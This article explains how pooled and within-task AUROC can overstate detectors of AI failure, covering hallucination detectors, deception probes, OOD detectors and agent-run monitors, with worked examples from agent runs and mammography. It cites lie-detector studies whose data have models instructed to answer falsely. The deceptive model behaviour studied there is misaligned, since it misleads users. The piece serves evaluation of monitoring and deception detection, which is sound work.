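# Pooled and Stratified Metrics for Judging Detectors of Model Failure

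## What a failure detector's score is meant to show

A failure detector is any procedure that scores something an AI model has produced or received, where a higher score should indicate that failure is more likely. The score may apply to a single answer, a long run of actions or an input, and failure may mean a false statement, a lie or an unsolved task. Developers want these scores because a language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. They also want them for agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, because an agent can use a lot of computing time before anyone learns that it made no progress.

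Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Published values of 0.85 or more are common. But most test sets mix easy tasks with hard ones, and a detector can get a high AUROC by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it cannot tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task.

### Four kinds of detector

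Hallucination detectors look for false or unsupported statements. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes one for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) on one try and a wrong one (G12D) on the next. The method samples ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" go together), and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread. In the simplest version, a group with a share p of the samples adds −p log p to the entropy. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, about 0.69. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times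 also gets 0, a limit the authors acknowledge.

A deception probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the layers of its network produce as it processes text. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a simple example. After the model has answered, the researchers ask it whether it lied in its last message, and they train the classifier on the activations at the word where the model replies yes or no.

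An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input is. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will still return one of its ten labels for a picture of something else, and the detector should give that picture a high score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, run such a test with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, as the unfamiliar data. "Failure" is a loose word here, because the detector is judged only on whether it can tell which set a picture came from. The best possible score for this task is an input's density in the unfamiliar data divided by its density in the familiar data, which doesn't take into account whether the classifier's prediction was right.

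The fourth kind is the agent-run monitor. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to estimate at each step whether a coding agent's current run will fail. Its input is the description of the software problem and the agent's eight most recent steps, and it always includes the latest step that changed the code. After enough high estimates, a controller stops the run and starts a new one, which can reuse the code edits from the abandoned run.

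### From scores to AUROC

A detector raises an alarm when its score reaches a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of failures that score at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of successes that do. Wang and colleagues count a stopped run as a false positive if it would have succeeded had the controller left it alone. They set thresholds that aim to lose about 5% of successful runs, and early stopping then saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) across four agents. A lower threshold catches more failures but also stops more runs that would have succeeded. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

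Suppose a detector scores six runs, giving the three failures 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the three successes 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.9, it catches one of the three failures and flags no successes. At 0.7, it catches two failures and flags one success. At 0.4, it catches all three failures and still flags only one success, so lowering the threshold further can only add false alarms. Plotting the share of failures caught against the share of successes flagged, and joining the points with straight lines, gives a curve with an area of 5/6 (0.833) beneath it.

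The same number comes from counting pairs, with no curve at all. Three failures and three successes make nine pairs. The failure at 0.9 outscores all three successes, for 3 points. The failure at 0.7 ties with one success and beats two, for 2.5 points, because a tie counts as half. The failure at 0.4 loses to one success and beats two, for 2 points. The total is 7.5 out of 9, again 0.833. In symbols, with s_F for the score of a random failure and s_S for the score of a random success:

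AUROC = P(s_F > s_S) + ½ P(s_F = s_S)

Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave this interpretation of the area for medical imaging in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Their pair is a diseased and a healthy subject, and the area is the probability that the reader rates the diseased one as more suspicious. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and a coin toss averages 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score doesn't change the area. Some authors score success instead of failure, which gives the same area if they also reverse the comparison.

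An AUROC depends on both the detector and the test set. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignores meaning and measures only the spread of wordings. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), the same method on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.884 on trivia questions and 0.688 on medical ones. The detector was the same in both cases, but the failures and successes that made up the pairs were different.

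### Groups inside the test data

The main thing to know about an AUROC is therefore which pairs it counts. A stratum is a group of test examples that share some condition, such as the same task, topic or model. Pooled AUROC ignores strata and compares every failure in the test set with every success. Within-stratum AUROC compares each failure only with successes from its own stratum, then averages the results over strata using weights that the researcher must state.

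*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that attempt the same task several times, and gives equal weight to every pair of one success and one failure on the same task. A task with two successes and three failures therefore contributes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A task that the agent always or never solves contributes none, so the within-stratum figure describes only the tasks with mixed outcomes.

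The two figures differ when the data contain a confounder, a property related both to the detector's score and to the failure label. For agents, the obvious confounder is task difficulty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case from deception research, in the first version of its own data. The false answers came from models instructed to play a character such as a flat-earther, and the true answers came from the same models instructed to be a helpful assistant, so the instruction alone predicts the label perfectly. Because a probe that detected only the instruction would get a perfect score on such data without detecting falsehood, the researchers built a second version in which both kinds of answer follow the same instruction.

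A blind baseline, a predictor that has no access to the answer or run being judged, can show how much a confounder could be contributing. The term was used earlier in research on whether a text was in a model's training data, where *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple predictors could separate the two groups of test texts without any information about the model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses a "question-only baseline" for mathematical reasoning. Its inputs are the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five surface counts such as the number of characters in the problem, and the identity of the model that will attempt it. These inputs are all available before the model produces any output, and they are the same for every attempt by one model at one problem. The baseline therefore gives those attempts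 the same score, so every pair is a tie and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Both tasks concern the web framework Django. The same agent, with the same underlying model, attempts each task ten times, failing django-10914 once and django-10973 nine times. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores each one by its task's failure rate would give 0.1 to all ten runs of the first task and 0.9 to all ten runs of the second.

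There are ten failures and ten successes among the 20 runs, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failure comes from | Success comes from | Pairs | Scores (failure, success) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9, 0.1 | win |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9, 0.9 | tie |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1, 0.1 | tie |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | loss |

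The predictor has 81 wins, 18 ties and 1 loss. Counting each tie as half a win gives 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100, a pooled AUROC of 0.900. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500.

Suppose a monitor ranks the two tasks in the same way but also picks out the failed runs within each task without a mistake. The 18 ties become wins, and the pooled figure rises to 0.99. If the monitor instead gets every comparison within a task backwards, the ties become losses and the figure drops to 0.81, which many readers would still consider respectable. As the number of tasks grows, same-task pairs become a smaller share of all pairs (about 0.07% in a 500-task data set examined in the same paper), and skill within tasks comes to have almost no effect on the pooled figure.

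The example favors the predictor by using failure rates that are available only after the runs are over and that include the outcome of the run being scored. A working version would have to estimate difficulty from the problem description or from earlier attempts, and would presumably do somewhat worse across tasks. Within a task, a score based only on the description would still be constant, so its result would still be 0.500.

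### Which cases are risky, and did this one fail?

People use a detector to judge which cases are risky, or to tell whether a particular run has failed or, if it is still in progress, is failing. The Django predictor is very good for the first purpose. A team with a limited budget could use its scores to decide which problems to give the agent, which to send to a stronger model and which to leave to a programmer. The predictor is useless for the second purpose. An engineer looking for the one successful run among ten finished runs of django-10973 would get a score of 0.9 for every run.

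Mixing up the two questions can cost money. Srinivasan and colleagues consider a monitor that tracks only the difficulty of the task and stops unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens, with no second attempt. Its user could get the same result without paying for those tokens by skipping the difficult tasks at the start.

It is not always clear which question a detector addresses. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, and Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as detecting when a prompt is likely to produce an arbitrary error. Yet the AUROC they report measures how well entropy separates incorrect answers from correct ones. If a model answered the sotorasib question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, both answers would get the same entropy, apart from sampling noise. This is not a problem in the other use they test, where the system declines to answer the questions with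 the highest entropy, but the score would not help someone choose between the two answers.

The dispute is over which of the two questions a pooled AUROC can help answer. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) predict task failure from the pattern of an agent's actions with an AUROC of up to 0.94, and they offer the method as a basis for monitoring agents while they run. Bulut notes a similar range, 0.79 to 0.95, for probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer, and argues that such figures alone cannot establish that a probe has detected anything about the particular attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues take the same position on agents, arguing that a high pooled figure can support a decision about where to allocate computation, but that a decision to stop a run needs evidence from comparisons within a task. They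 do not claim that runs carry no warning signs of their own. A pooled AUROC of 0.94 does not show whether a monitor can support both decisions or only the first.

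## The mathematics of pooling groups into one AUROC

A pooled AUROC is computed over every pair of one failure and one success in the test set. Suppose the test set contains F failures and S successes, of which F_k and S_k are in stratum k. Then F_k × S_k of the F × S pairs lie within stratum k. After counting these pairs for every stratum, the remaining pairs each match a failure from one stratum with a success from another.

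Total the points from wins and ties separately for the same-stratum and the cross-stratum pairs, divide by F × S, and the result is

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

w = (F_1 S_1 + F_2 S_2 + … + F_K S_K) / (F × S)

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same stratum, "within" is the average score of those pairs, and "cross" is the average score of the others. The identity is exact for any detector and any test set, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the within average gives every pair equal weight. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use this identity for agent runs, and Bulut derives it for attempts at mathematical problems.

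Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, split the total more finely, with credit scoring and fraud detection in mind. They use a separate term for each combination of a failure's stratum i and a success's stratum j, with weight F_i S_j / (F × S). They illustrate this with an example of six cases in two clusters. In the first cluster, the two positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative scores 0.4. In the second, the positive scores 0.6 and the negatives score 0.7 and 0.3. Eight of the nine positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the overall AUROC is 0.889. The one mistake (0.6 against 0.7) is inside the second cluster, where the AUROC is 0.5. In the two-part form, w is 4/9, the within-stratum AUROC is 0.75 and the cross-stratum AUROC is 1.

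Two-group versions of the decomposition appeared before Sudjianto and Liu's, which they describe as the first formal one they know of. One is in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), and another in an appendix to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data. The algebra is simple enough that researchers in several fields have probably found it independently.

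For example, a test set might have two groups of 100 examples each. Group 1 is easy, with 90 successes and 10 failures, and group 2 is hard, with 10 successes and 90 failures. (The two Django tasks had the same proportions.) The 100 failures and 100 successes form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. Each group supplies 900 same-group pairs, so w = 1,800 / 10,000 = 0.18. Of the 8,200 cross-group pairs, 8,100 pair a failure from group 2 with a success from group 1, and only 100 pair a failure from group 1 with a success from group 2.

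A group-only detector, like the predictor in the Django example, gives one score to everything in group 1 and a higher score to everything in group 2. Its within-group AUROC is 0.50, its cross-group AUROC is 8,100 / 8,200 = 0.988, and its pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

### Why the same-stratum share is usually small

The share w is also the chance that a failure and a success, drawn independently at random, come from the same stratum. More strata make such a coincidence less likely. If K strata have equal numbers of examples, f_k is the failure rate in stratum k and f is the overall failure rate, then

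w = (1/K) × [mean of f_k(1 − f_k)] / [f(1 − f)]

The ratio on the right is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when every stratum has the same failure rate. So w cannot exceed 1/K, and it falls as the failure rates spread apart. In the two-group example, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so w is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

In the agent data, which cover 500 tasks with ten runs of each, the ceiling is 0.2%. The actual share is lower, about 0.07%, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a share of 0.0034% in a collection of 6,306 tasks. Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would make the within figure more precise but would not raise the ceiling, since 1/K depends only on the number of tasks.

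With one example per stratum, F_k × S_k is always 0, because a single example is either a failure or a success. Then w is 0 and the pooled AUROC consists entirely of cross-stratum comparisons. Bulut points out that studies that probe a model's reasoning typically use this design, with one attempt per problem. To show that such a probe detects something about the attempt, a researcher can collect several attempts per problem or test whether the probe adds anything to a question-only baseline.

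Skill at judging individual runs can affect the pooled figure even when w is tiny. If a detector responds to signs of failure that look the same in every stratum, those signs will also help it rank cross-stratum pairs correctly. A small w means only that the pooled figure doesn't show what produced it.

### Shifting the scores of one group

Suppose an example-level detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for successes and 1.19 for failures, in both groups. The difference between a random failure's score and a random success's score then has a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that it is positive is Φ(1.19/√2) = Φ(0.84) = 0.80, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is the same whichever group each example comes from, so the within-group, cross-group and pooled AUROCs are all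 0.80.

This produces a Simpson-type reversal. The example-level detector has a higher AUROC than the group-only detector in both groups (0.80 to 0.50) but a lower one in the pooled data (0.80 to 0.90). Its lead of 0.30 on same-group pairs contributes 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054 to the pooled difference, while the group-only detector's lead of 0.188 on cross-group pairs contributes 0.82 × 0.188 = 0.154 in the other direction. For any two detectors, the one that is worse in every stratum has the higher pooled AUROC if its lead on cross-stratum pairs, multiplied by 1 − w, exceeds its deficit on same-stratum pairs, multiplied by w.

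Real detectors seldom keep the same scale across groups. A method that measures how much a model's sampled answers vary might give higher scores to open-ended questions than to yes-or-no questions, whether or not the answers are right. Adding 1.19 to every score in group 2 imitates this. The order of the scores inside each group is unchanged, so the within-group AUROC is still 0.80. But group 2's failures now score 2.38 higher on average than group 1's successes, and a random failure from group 2 outscores a random success from group 1 95% of the time. Subtracting 1.19 instead gives group 2's failures the same mean score as group 1's successes, so the failure scores higher only half the time.

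| Failure from | Success from | Share of pairs | Group-only | Example-level | Example-level, group 2 shifted +1.19 | Example-level, group 2 shifted −1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 81% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 1% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
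| **Pooled AUROC** | | | **0.90** | **0.80** | **0.92** | **0.56** |
| Pooled AUROC if each group had 50 failures and 50 successes | | 25% each | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A detector with the same skill inside each group can have a pooled AUROC of 0.92, 0.80 or 0.56, depending on a constant that someone could add or remove after scoring. Larger shifts move the pooled figure towards 0.15 if they lower group 2's scores and towards 0.95 if they raise them.

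In the last row of the table, both groups have the same failure rate, and a shift in either direction lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76. The shift raises the AUROC for one kind of cross-group pair from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers it for the other from 0.80 to 0.50. Because the failure rates are equal, the two kinds are equally common, so the larger loss outweighs the gain. As the shift grows, the AUROC across all cross-group pairs tends towards 0.50 and the pooled AUROC towards 0.65.

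The column for the upward shift also shows how much the make-up of the test set matters. Its four pairwise figures are the same in both versions of the data, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.92 in one and 0.76 in the other, because the four kinds of pair are weighted differently in each. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* makes this criticism of a fairness measure that merges the examples about one subgroup with a background sample and computes a single AUROC. The measure is a weighted average of four AUROCs, so it can change when only the numbers of examples change. In a single homogeneous population, AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of failures, and people often recommend it for that reason. But a pooled AUROC can change when the proportions change by different amounts in different strata.

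### When pooling inflates and when it attenuates

Biostatisticians met this problem long before anyone was testing language models. Their "marker" is the detector's score, their "cases" and "controls" are the failures and successes, and a "covariate" is any further property of the patient or the test, such as age or the hospital where a nurse drew the blood. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, describe a hypothetical marker at two study centers. Its values run higher at one center, among controls as well as cases, but it separates cases from controls equally well at both. They consider two scenarios:

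- Cases make up 36% of the people at the center with low values and 83% at the center with high values. The pooled ROC curve lies above the curve that the two centers share, so pooling inflates the marker's accuracy.
- Cases make up 50% at both centers. The pooled curve lies below the shared curve, so pooling attenuates the marker's accuracy.

These correspond to the 0.92 and 0.76 in the two-group example. A single threshold illustrates why. If the detector raises an alarm at scores of 1.19 or more in the version with group 2 shifted up, the alarm goes off for 12% of successes and 50% of failures in group 1, and for 50% of successes and 88% of failures in group 2. Both pairs of rates lie on the same ROC curve because the detector separates failures from successes equally well in both groups.

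If the groups have equal failure rates, the pooled point is halfway between the two groups' points, with a false positive rate of 31% and a true positive rate of 69%. This is below the curve because the curve bulges upward. Within either group, a false positive rate of 31% would go with a true positive rate of 75%. The original failure rates change the weights in the averages. Nine-tenths of the successes are in group 1, so the pooled false positive rate falls to 16%, and nine-tenths of the failures are in group 2, so the pooled true positive rate rises to 84%. Within either group, a false positive rate of 16% goes with a true positive rate of only 57%.

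A third possibility is that the stratum with more failures has lower scores, as in the version with a pooled AUROC of 0.56. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) illustrates all three outcomes with a continuous covariate such as age. In one example, the test result rises with the covariate by the same amount in healthy and diseased people, so the test is equally accurate at every value. The distributions in this example imply an AUROC of 0.72 at any fixed value of the covariate. The pooled AUROC works out at 0.70 if the covariate has the same distribution in healthy and diseased people, 0.91 if diseased people have higher values, and 0.38, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, if healthy people do.

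*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives a real example of inflation. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and PSA tends to rise with age even without cancer. The pooled ROC curve therefore partly reflects how well PSA separates older men from younger ones, which a doctor can do without a blood test.

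Balancing the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Researchers studying PSA matched each of 429 men from the Physicians' Health Study who had developed prostate cancer to three men without it who were within a year of the same age. Age could then no longer help to tell cases from controls, but PSA still varied with age, so comparing a case aged 50 with a control aged 75 still mixed the effect of cancer with the effect of age. Janes and Pepe warn that a pooled ROC curve from these matched data is attenuated. Similarly, if a hallucination benchmark has equal numbers of true and false answers on every topic but a detector's scores shift between topics, the pooled AUROC should tend to understate how well the detector works within a topic.

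Pooling makes no difference if the controls' marker values have the same distribution in every stratum. It pulls the AUROC toward 0.5 if the covariate is unrelated to the outcome and affects the marker's values but not its accuracy. In other cases, Janes and Pepe call the relationship between the pooled and adjusted curves complex. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez note that the two curves can cross, so that pooling overstates the test's performance at some thresholds and not at others. Reversals also occur outside medicine. In *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) study maps that predict where a tree species or a mineral deposit will occur. They find that the AUROC can change markedly, to the point of Simpson's paradox, when the analyst looks at only part of the region.

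### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

The solution that Janes and Pepe propose is to give each stratum its own threshold. Choose a false positive rate t. In each stratum z, find the threshold c_z(t) that flags a share t of that stratum's successes. Then count the failures in the whole test set that exceed the threshold for their own stratum:

AROC(t) = P(a random failure's score exceeds c_z(t), where z is that failure's stratum)

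Plotting this against t gives the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. If the detector is equally accurate in every stratum, this is the curve they all share. Otherwise, it is an average of the strata's curves, weighted by each stratum's share of the failures. The pooled curve is not such an average, because it uses one threshold for everyone and lets the false positive rate differ between strata. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio (2020), who introduce a software package for these curves in *ROCnReg*, stress that the pooled curve can mislead even when the test is equally accurate for everyone.

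Another way to get the same curve is to replace each score with its percentile among the successes in its own stratum, pool the percentiles, and draw an ordinary ROC curve. In the two-group example, adding 1.19 to every score in group 2, or subtracting it, leaves every percentile unchanged, so the adjusted area is 0.80 in all versions. The group-only detector gives every case in a group the same score, so its adjusted area is 0.50.

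The area under the adjusted curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure outscores a randomly chosen success with the same covariate value. This is a within-stratum AUROC, except that it weights strata by their number of failures instead of their number of pairs. Janes and colleagues prefer to report the share of cases that the marker detects at a fixed false positive rate, because the area describes a choice doctors never face, which is deciding which of two patients is the sick one. In the matched PSA data, Janes and Pepe estimate that the test would detect 18% of the men who went on to develop prostate cancer if the threshold for each age flagged 2.5% of the healthy men of that age (95% confidence interval 14% to 23%). If the thresholds flagged 5% of healthy men, the test would detect 27% (23% to 32%). An engineer deciding how many good runs a detector may falsely flag has a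 similar problem, and might also find this detection rate more useful than an area.

Janes and Pepe also distinguish a marker's covariate-adjusted accuracy from the accuracy of the marker and covariate combined. In one of their examples, the marker and the covariate are each good classifiers, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart between cases and controls, but the two have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The marker alone has an AUROC of about 0.86. Among people with the same covariate value, their numbers imply an AUROC of about 0.60, because the covariate already captures most of what the marker measures. The marker and covariate together still classify well.

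The two-group example also has a best way to combine group and score. Adding 3.69 to the scores in group 2 ranks the examples by their probability of failure given both (3.69 is the difference in log-odds between the groups, ln 81, divided by 1.19). This gives a pooled AUROC of 0.954, close to the most that any shift can achieve, and leaves the within-group AUROC at 0.80. So a shift between strata isn't necessarily a defect, and it is a legitimate use of what is known about the groups when the goal is to rank all 200 examples by risk.

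### Several kinds of failure and one set of successes

Sometimes only the failures come in kinds. A test of a lie detector might compare honest answers with bluffs, white lies and sabotage, and a test of an out-of-distribution detector might compare one set of familiar pictures with several unfamiliar sets. In Sudjianto and Liu's decomposition, this amounts to having a single group of successes. The weight of failure kind m is then F_m × S / (F × S), and S cancels:

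pooled = p_1 A_1 + p_2 A_2 + … + p_M A_M

where p_m is the share of failures that are of kind m, and A_m is the AUROC for that kind against the common successes. The aggregate is an average weighted by prevalence, and no extra cross term is left over.

In the one-sided case, the aggregate therefore always lies between the lowest and the highest of its components, whereas it can exceed all of them when both failures and successes vary by stratum. If one detector is better than another on every kind of failure, it is also better in aggregate on the same data, so a Simpson-type reversal is impossible.

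The aggregate still depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for invented citations and 0.55 for subtle errors of reasoning. If 80% of the failures are invented citations, the aggregate is 0.87, and if only 20% are, it is 0.63. A second detector with 0.75 on both kinds scores 0.75 whatever the mix, so it ranks below the first detector on one test set and above it on the other. Anyone who quotes the aggregate is therefore also making a claim about how common each kind of failure is, and the proportions in a benchmark may reflect little more than which examples were easy to collect.

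### Fully confounded test sets

All of this assumes that the within figure is defined. It is undefined in a fully confounded test set, where each stratum holds only failures or only successes. Every product F_k × S_k is then 0, so w is 0 and the within figure is 0 divided by 0. This is different from a within figure of 0.50, because the data contain no evidence about whether the detector works inside a stratum.

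*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that DeGrave and colleagues exposed in 2021. Developers had trained AI models to find Covid-19 in chest X-rays, using positive images from some datasets and negative images from others, so the models could succeed by recognizing the dataset. The first version of the lie-detection data from von Klinski and colleagues had the same structure, because the instruction to play a character was enough to predict the label.

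Reweighting or adjustment cannot fix a test set like this, because it contains no pairs of a failure and a success from the same stratum. Someone has to collect the missing examples, such as X-rays of healthy people from the hospitals that supplied the Covid-19 cases. A few would make the within-stratum figure computable but hardly reliable. A stratum with 500 failures and one success has 500 same-stratum pairs, but they all depend on the score of that one success.

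Formally, a test set with one attempt per problem is also fully confounded, since each problem is its own stratum. But it allows more analysis than a test set in which two data sources coincide with the two labels, where a baseline given the source scores 1.0 and no detector can do better. With one attempt per problem, researchers can group the problems into topics or difficulty bands that contain both outcomes, and compare within those groups. They can also train a blind baseline on some problems and test it on others to see how much of the pooled AUROC the question can account for.

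### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue and colleagues observed the predicted inflation in a real system. They trained an image classifier to detect breast cancer in X-ray exams from a US hospital system and a UK national screening database. Their test set had 11,593 US exams, of which 102 (0.9%) showed cancer, and 1,880 UK exams, of which 590 (31.4%) did. The UK rate is high because the database's creators deliberately enriched it with cancers. The classifier's AUROC was 0.838 on the US exams, 0.892 on the UK exams and 0.945 on the two together.

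The exam counts are enough to decompose the pooled AUROC of 0.945. About 22% of the pairs match a cancer with a healthy exam from the same country. Another 77% match a UK cancer with a healthy US exam, and the remaining 1.5% match a US cancer with a healthy UK exam. The AUROC is 0.859 for the same-country pairs and 0.969 for the cross-country pairs. The researchers report that the AUROC for UK cancers against healthy US exams was 0.367 higher than the AUROC for US cancers against healthy UK exams. Given the overall cross-country AUROC, the two values are about 0.98 and 0.61, respectively.

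The classifier gave higher scores to UK exams in general, with or without cancer. The country was not hard to detect, since a separate network trained only to say which collection an image came from reached an AUROC of 0.954. To discourage the shortcut, Tsue and colleagues trained a second version that drew cancers and healthy exams equally from both collections. A third version also left out diagnostic exams, which doctors order when they already suspect something and which show cancer far more often than routine screening. The within and cross columns below follow from their published figures and exam counts:

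| Training data | US | UK | Within country | Cross country | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.859 | 0.969 | 0.945 |
| Balanced by country | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.905 |

Each change improved the classifier in both countries but lowered its merged AUROC. A developer choosing among the three versions by merged AUROC would have picked the one that performed worst in both countries. The size of the US improvement is uncertain because the data include only 102 US cancers, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.792 to 0.878 for the original, 0.844 to 0.912 for the last version). The drop in merged AUROC is much clearer.

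Two further results complicate the use of stratified figures as a check. When Tsue and colleagues split the exams by scanner model, the pooled AUROC was no higher than the best of the separate ones, even though the classifier tended to give higher scores to exams from the newer scanner. An unremarkable pooled AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a shift in scores between groups. Also, splitting by country removes only the effect of country. In an early experiment, the researchers erased the breast from every image and left only the printed labels that indicate the side and angle of the view. A network trained on these images still reached an AUROC of 0.691 on the US exams, apparently because cancer was about twice as common in US images without a label. The team deleted the labels before training the classifiers in the table, but an unnoticed confounder of this kind would have inflated the US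 figure as well as the pooled one.

The decomposition puts a floor under the within figure. Since the cross figure can't exceed 1,

within ≥ 1 − (1 − pooled) / w

For the original mammography classifier, this gives at least 0.75, so the merged result showed that the classifier had skill within countries, though less than it seemed to have. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* notes that if a pooled AUROC is exactly 1, every within-group and cross-group AUROC must also be 1. Below 1, a pooled AUROC guarantees better-than-chance ranking within strata only if it is above 1 − w/2. This threshold is 0.91 in the two-group example and about 0.9997 for the 500 agent tasks.

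A pooled AUROC of 0.94 on those tasks is therefore consistent with any within-task AUROC from 0 to 1, though this doesn't make a low value more likely than a high one. The algebra can show that task difficulty could explain a monitor's result, but not that it does for any particular monitor. Testing that requires several attempts at the same task.

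## Evidence from repeated attempts at the same task

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers can therefore hold difficulty fixed by running the same model on each task several times and treating each task as a stratum. A detector that responds only to the task then has a within-stratum (here, within-task) AUROC of 0.5.

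The comparison needs tasks with mixed outcomes. If a model succeeds with probability q on each attempt, r attempts include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. A task that the model solves 90% of the time has a 65% chance of showing both outcomes in ten attempts, but only a 27% chance in three.

### Five collections of agent runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this design to five public collections of agent runs. Two come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which tested whether a coding agent's activations predict properties of its program up to 50 steps later. These two collections contain the exact tokens each model processed, so other researchers can feed them back through the model and examine its activations. When a collection covers several models, each combination of model and task is a separate stratum.

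| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Strata with both outcomes | Same-stratum share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 926 (22.0%) | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 1,741 (27.6%) | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 500 (21.9%) | 0.0088% |
| Laguna runs | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 203 (40.6%) | 0.068% |
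| Qwen3.6 runs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 174 (34.8%) | – |

More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC therefore consist of runs from different strata. The number of same-stratum pairs also varies widely between collections. The SWE-agent collection has 220,055, whereas LiveClawBench has only 1,000. LiveClawBench has so few because its models made about three attempts at each task, and a stratum with three attempts supplies at most two pairs.

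### Predictions from the task alone

To see how far difficulty alone could go, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored every run by how often the same model failed the same task on its other attempts. This "difficulty oracle" uses nothing from the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs, at the top of the range that published monitors report (0.85 to 0.94), and 0.974 on the SWE-rebench runs. For the within-task comparison, the researchers gave every run of a task the same failure rate, so the oracle scores 0.500, as in the Django example. (Leaving out each run's own outcome would distort the within-task figure.)

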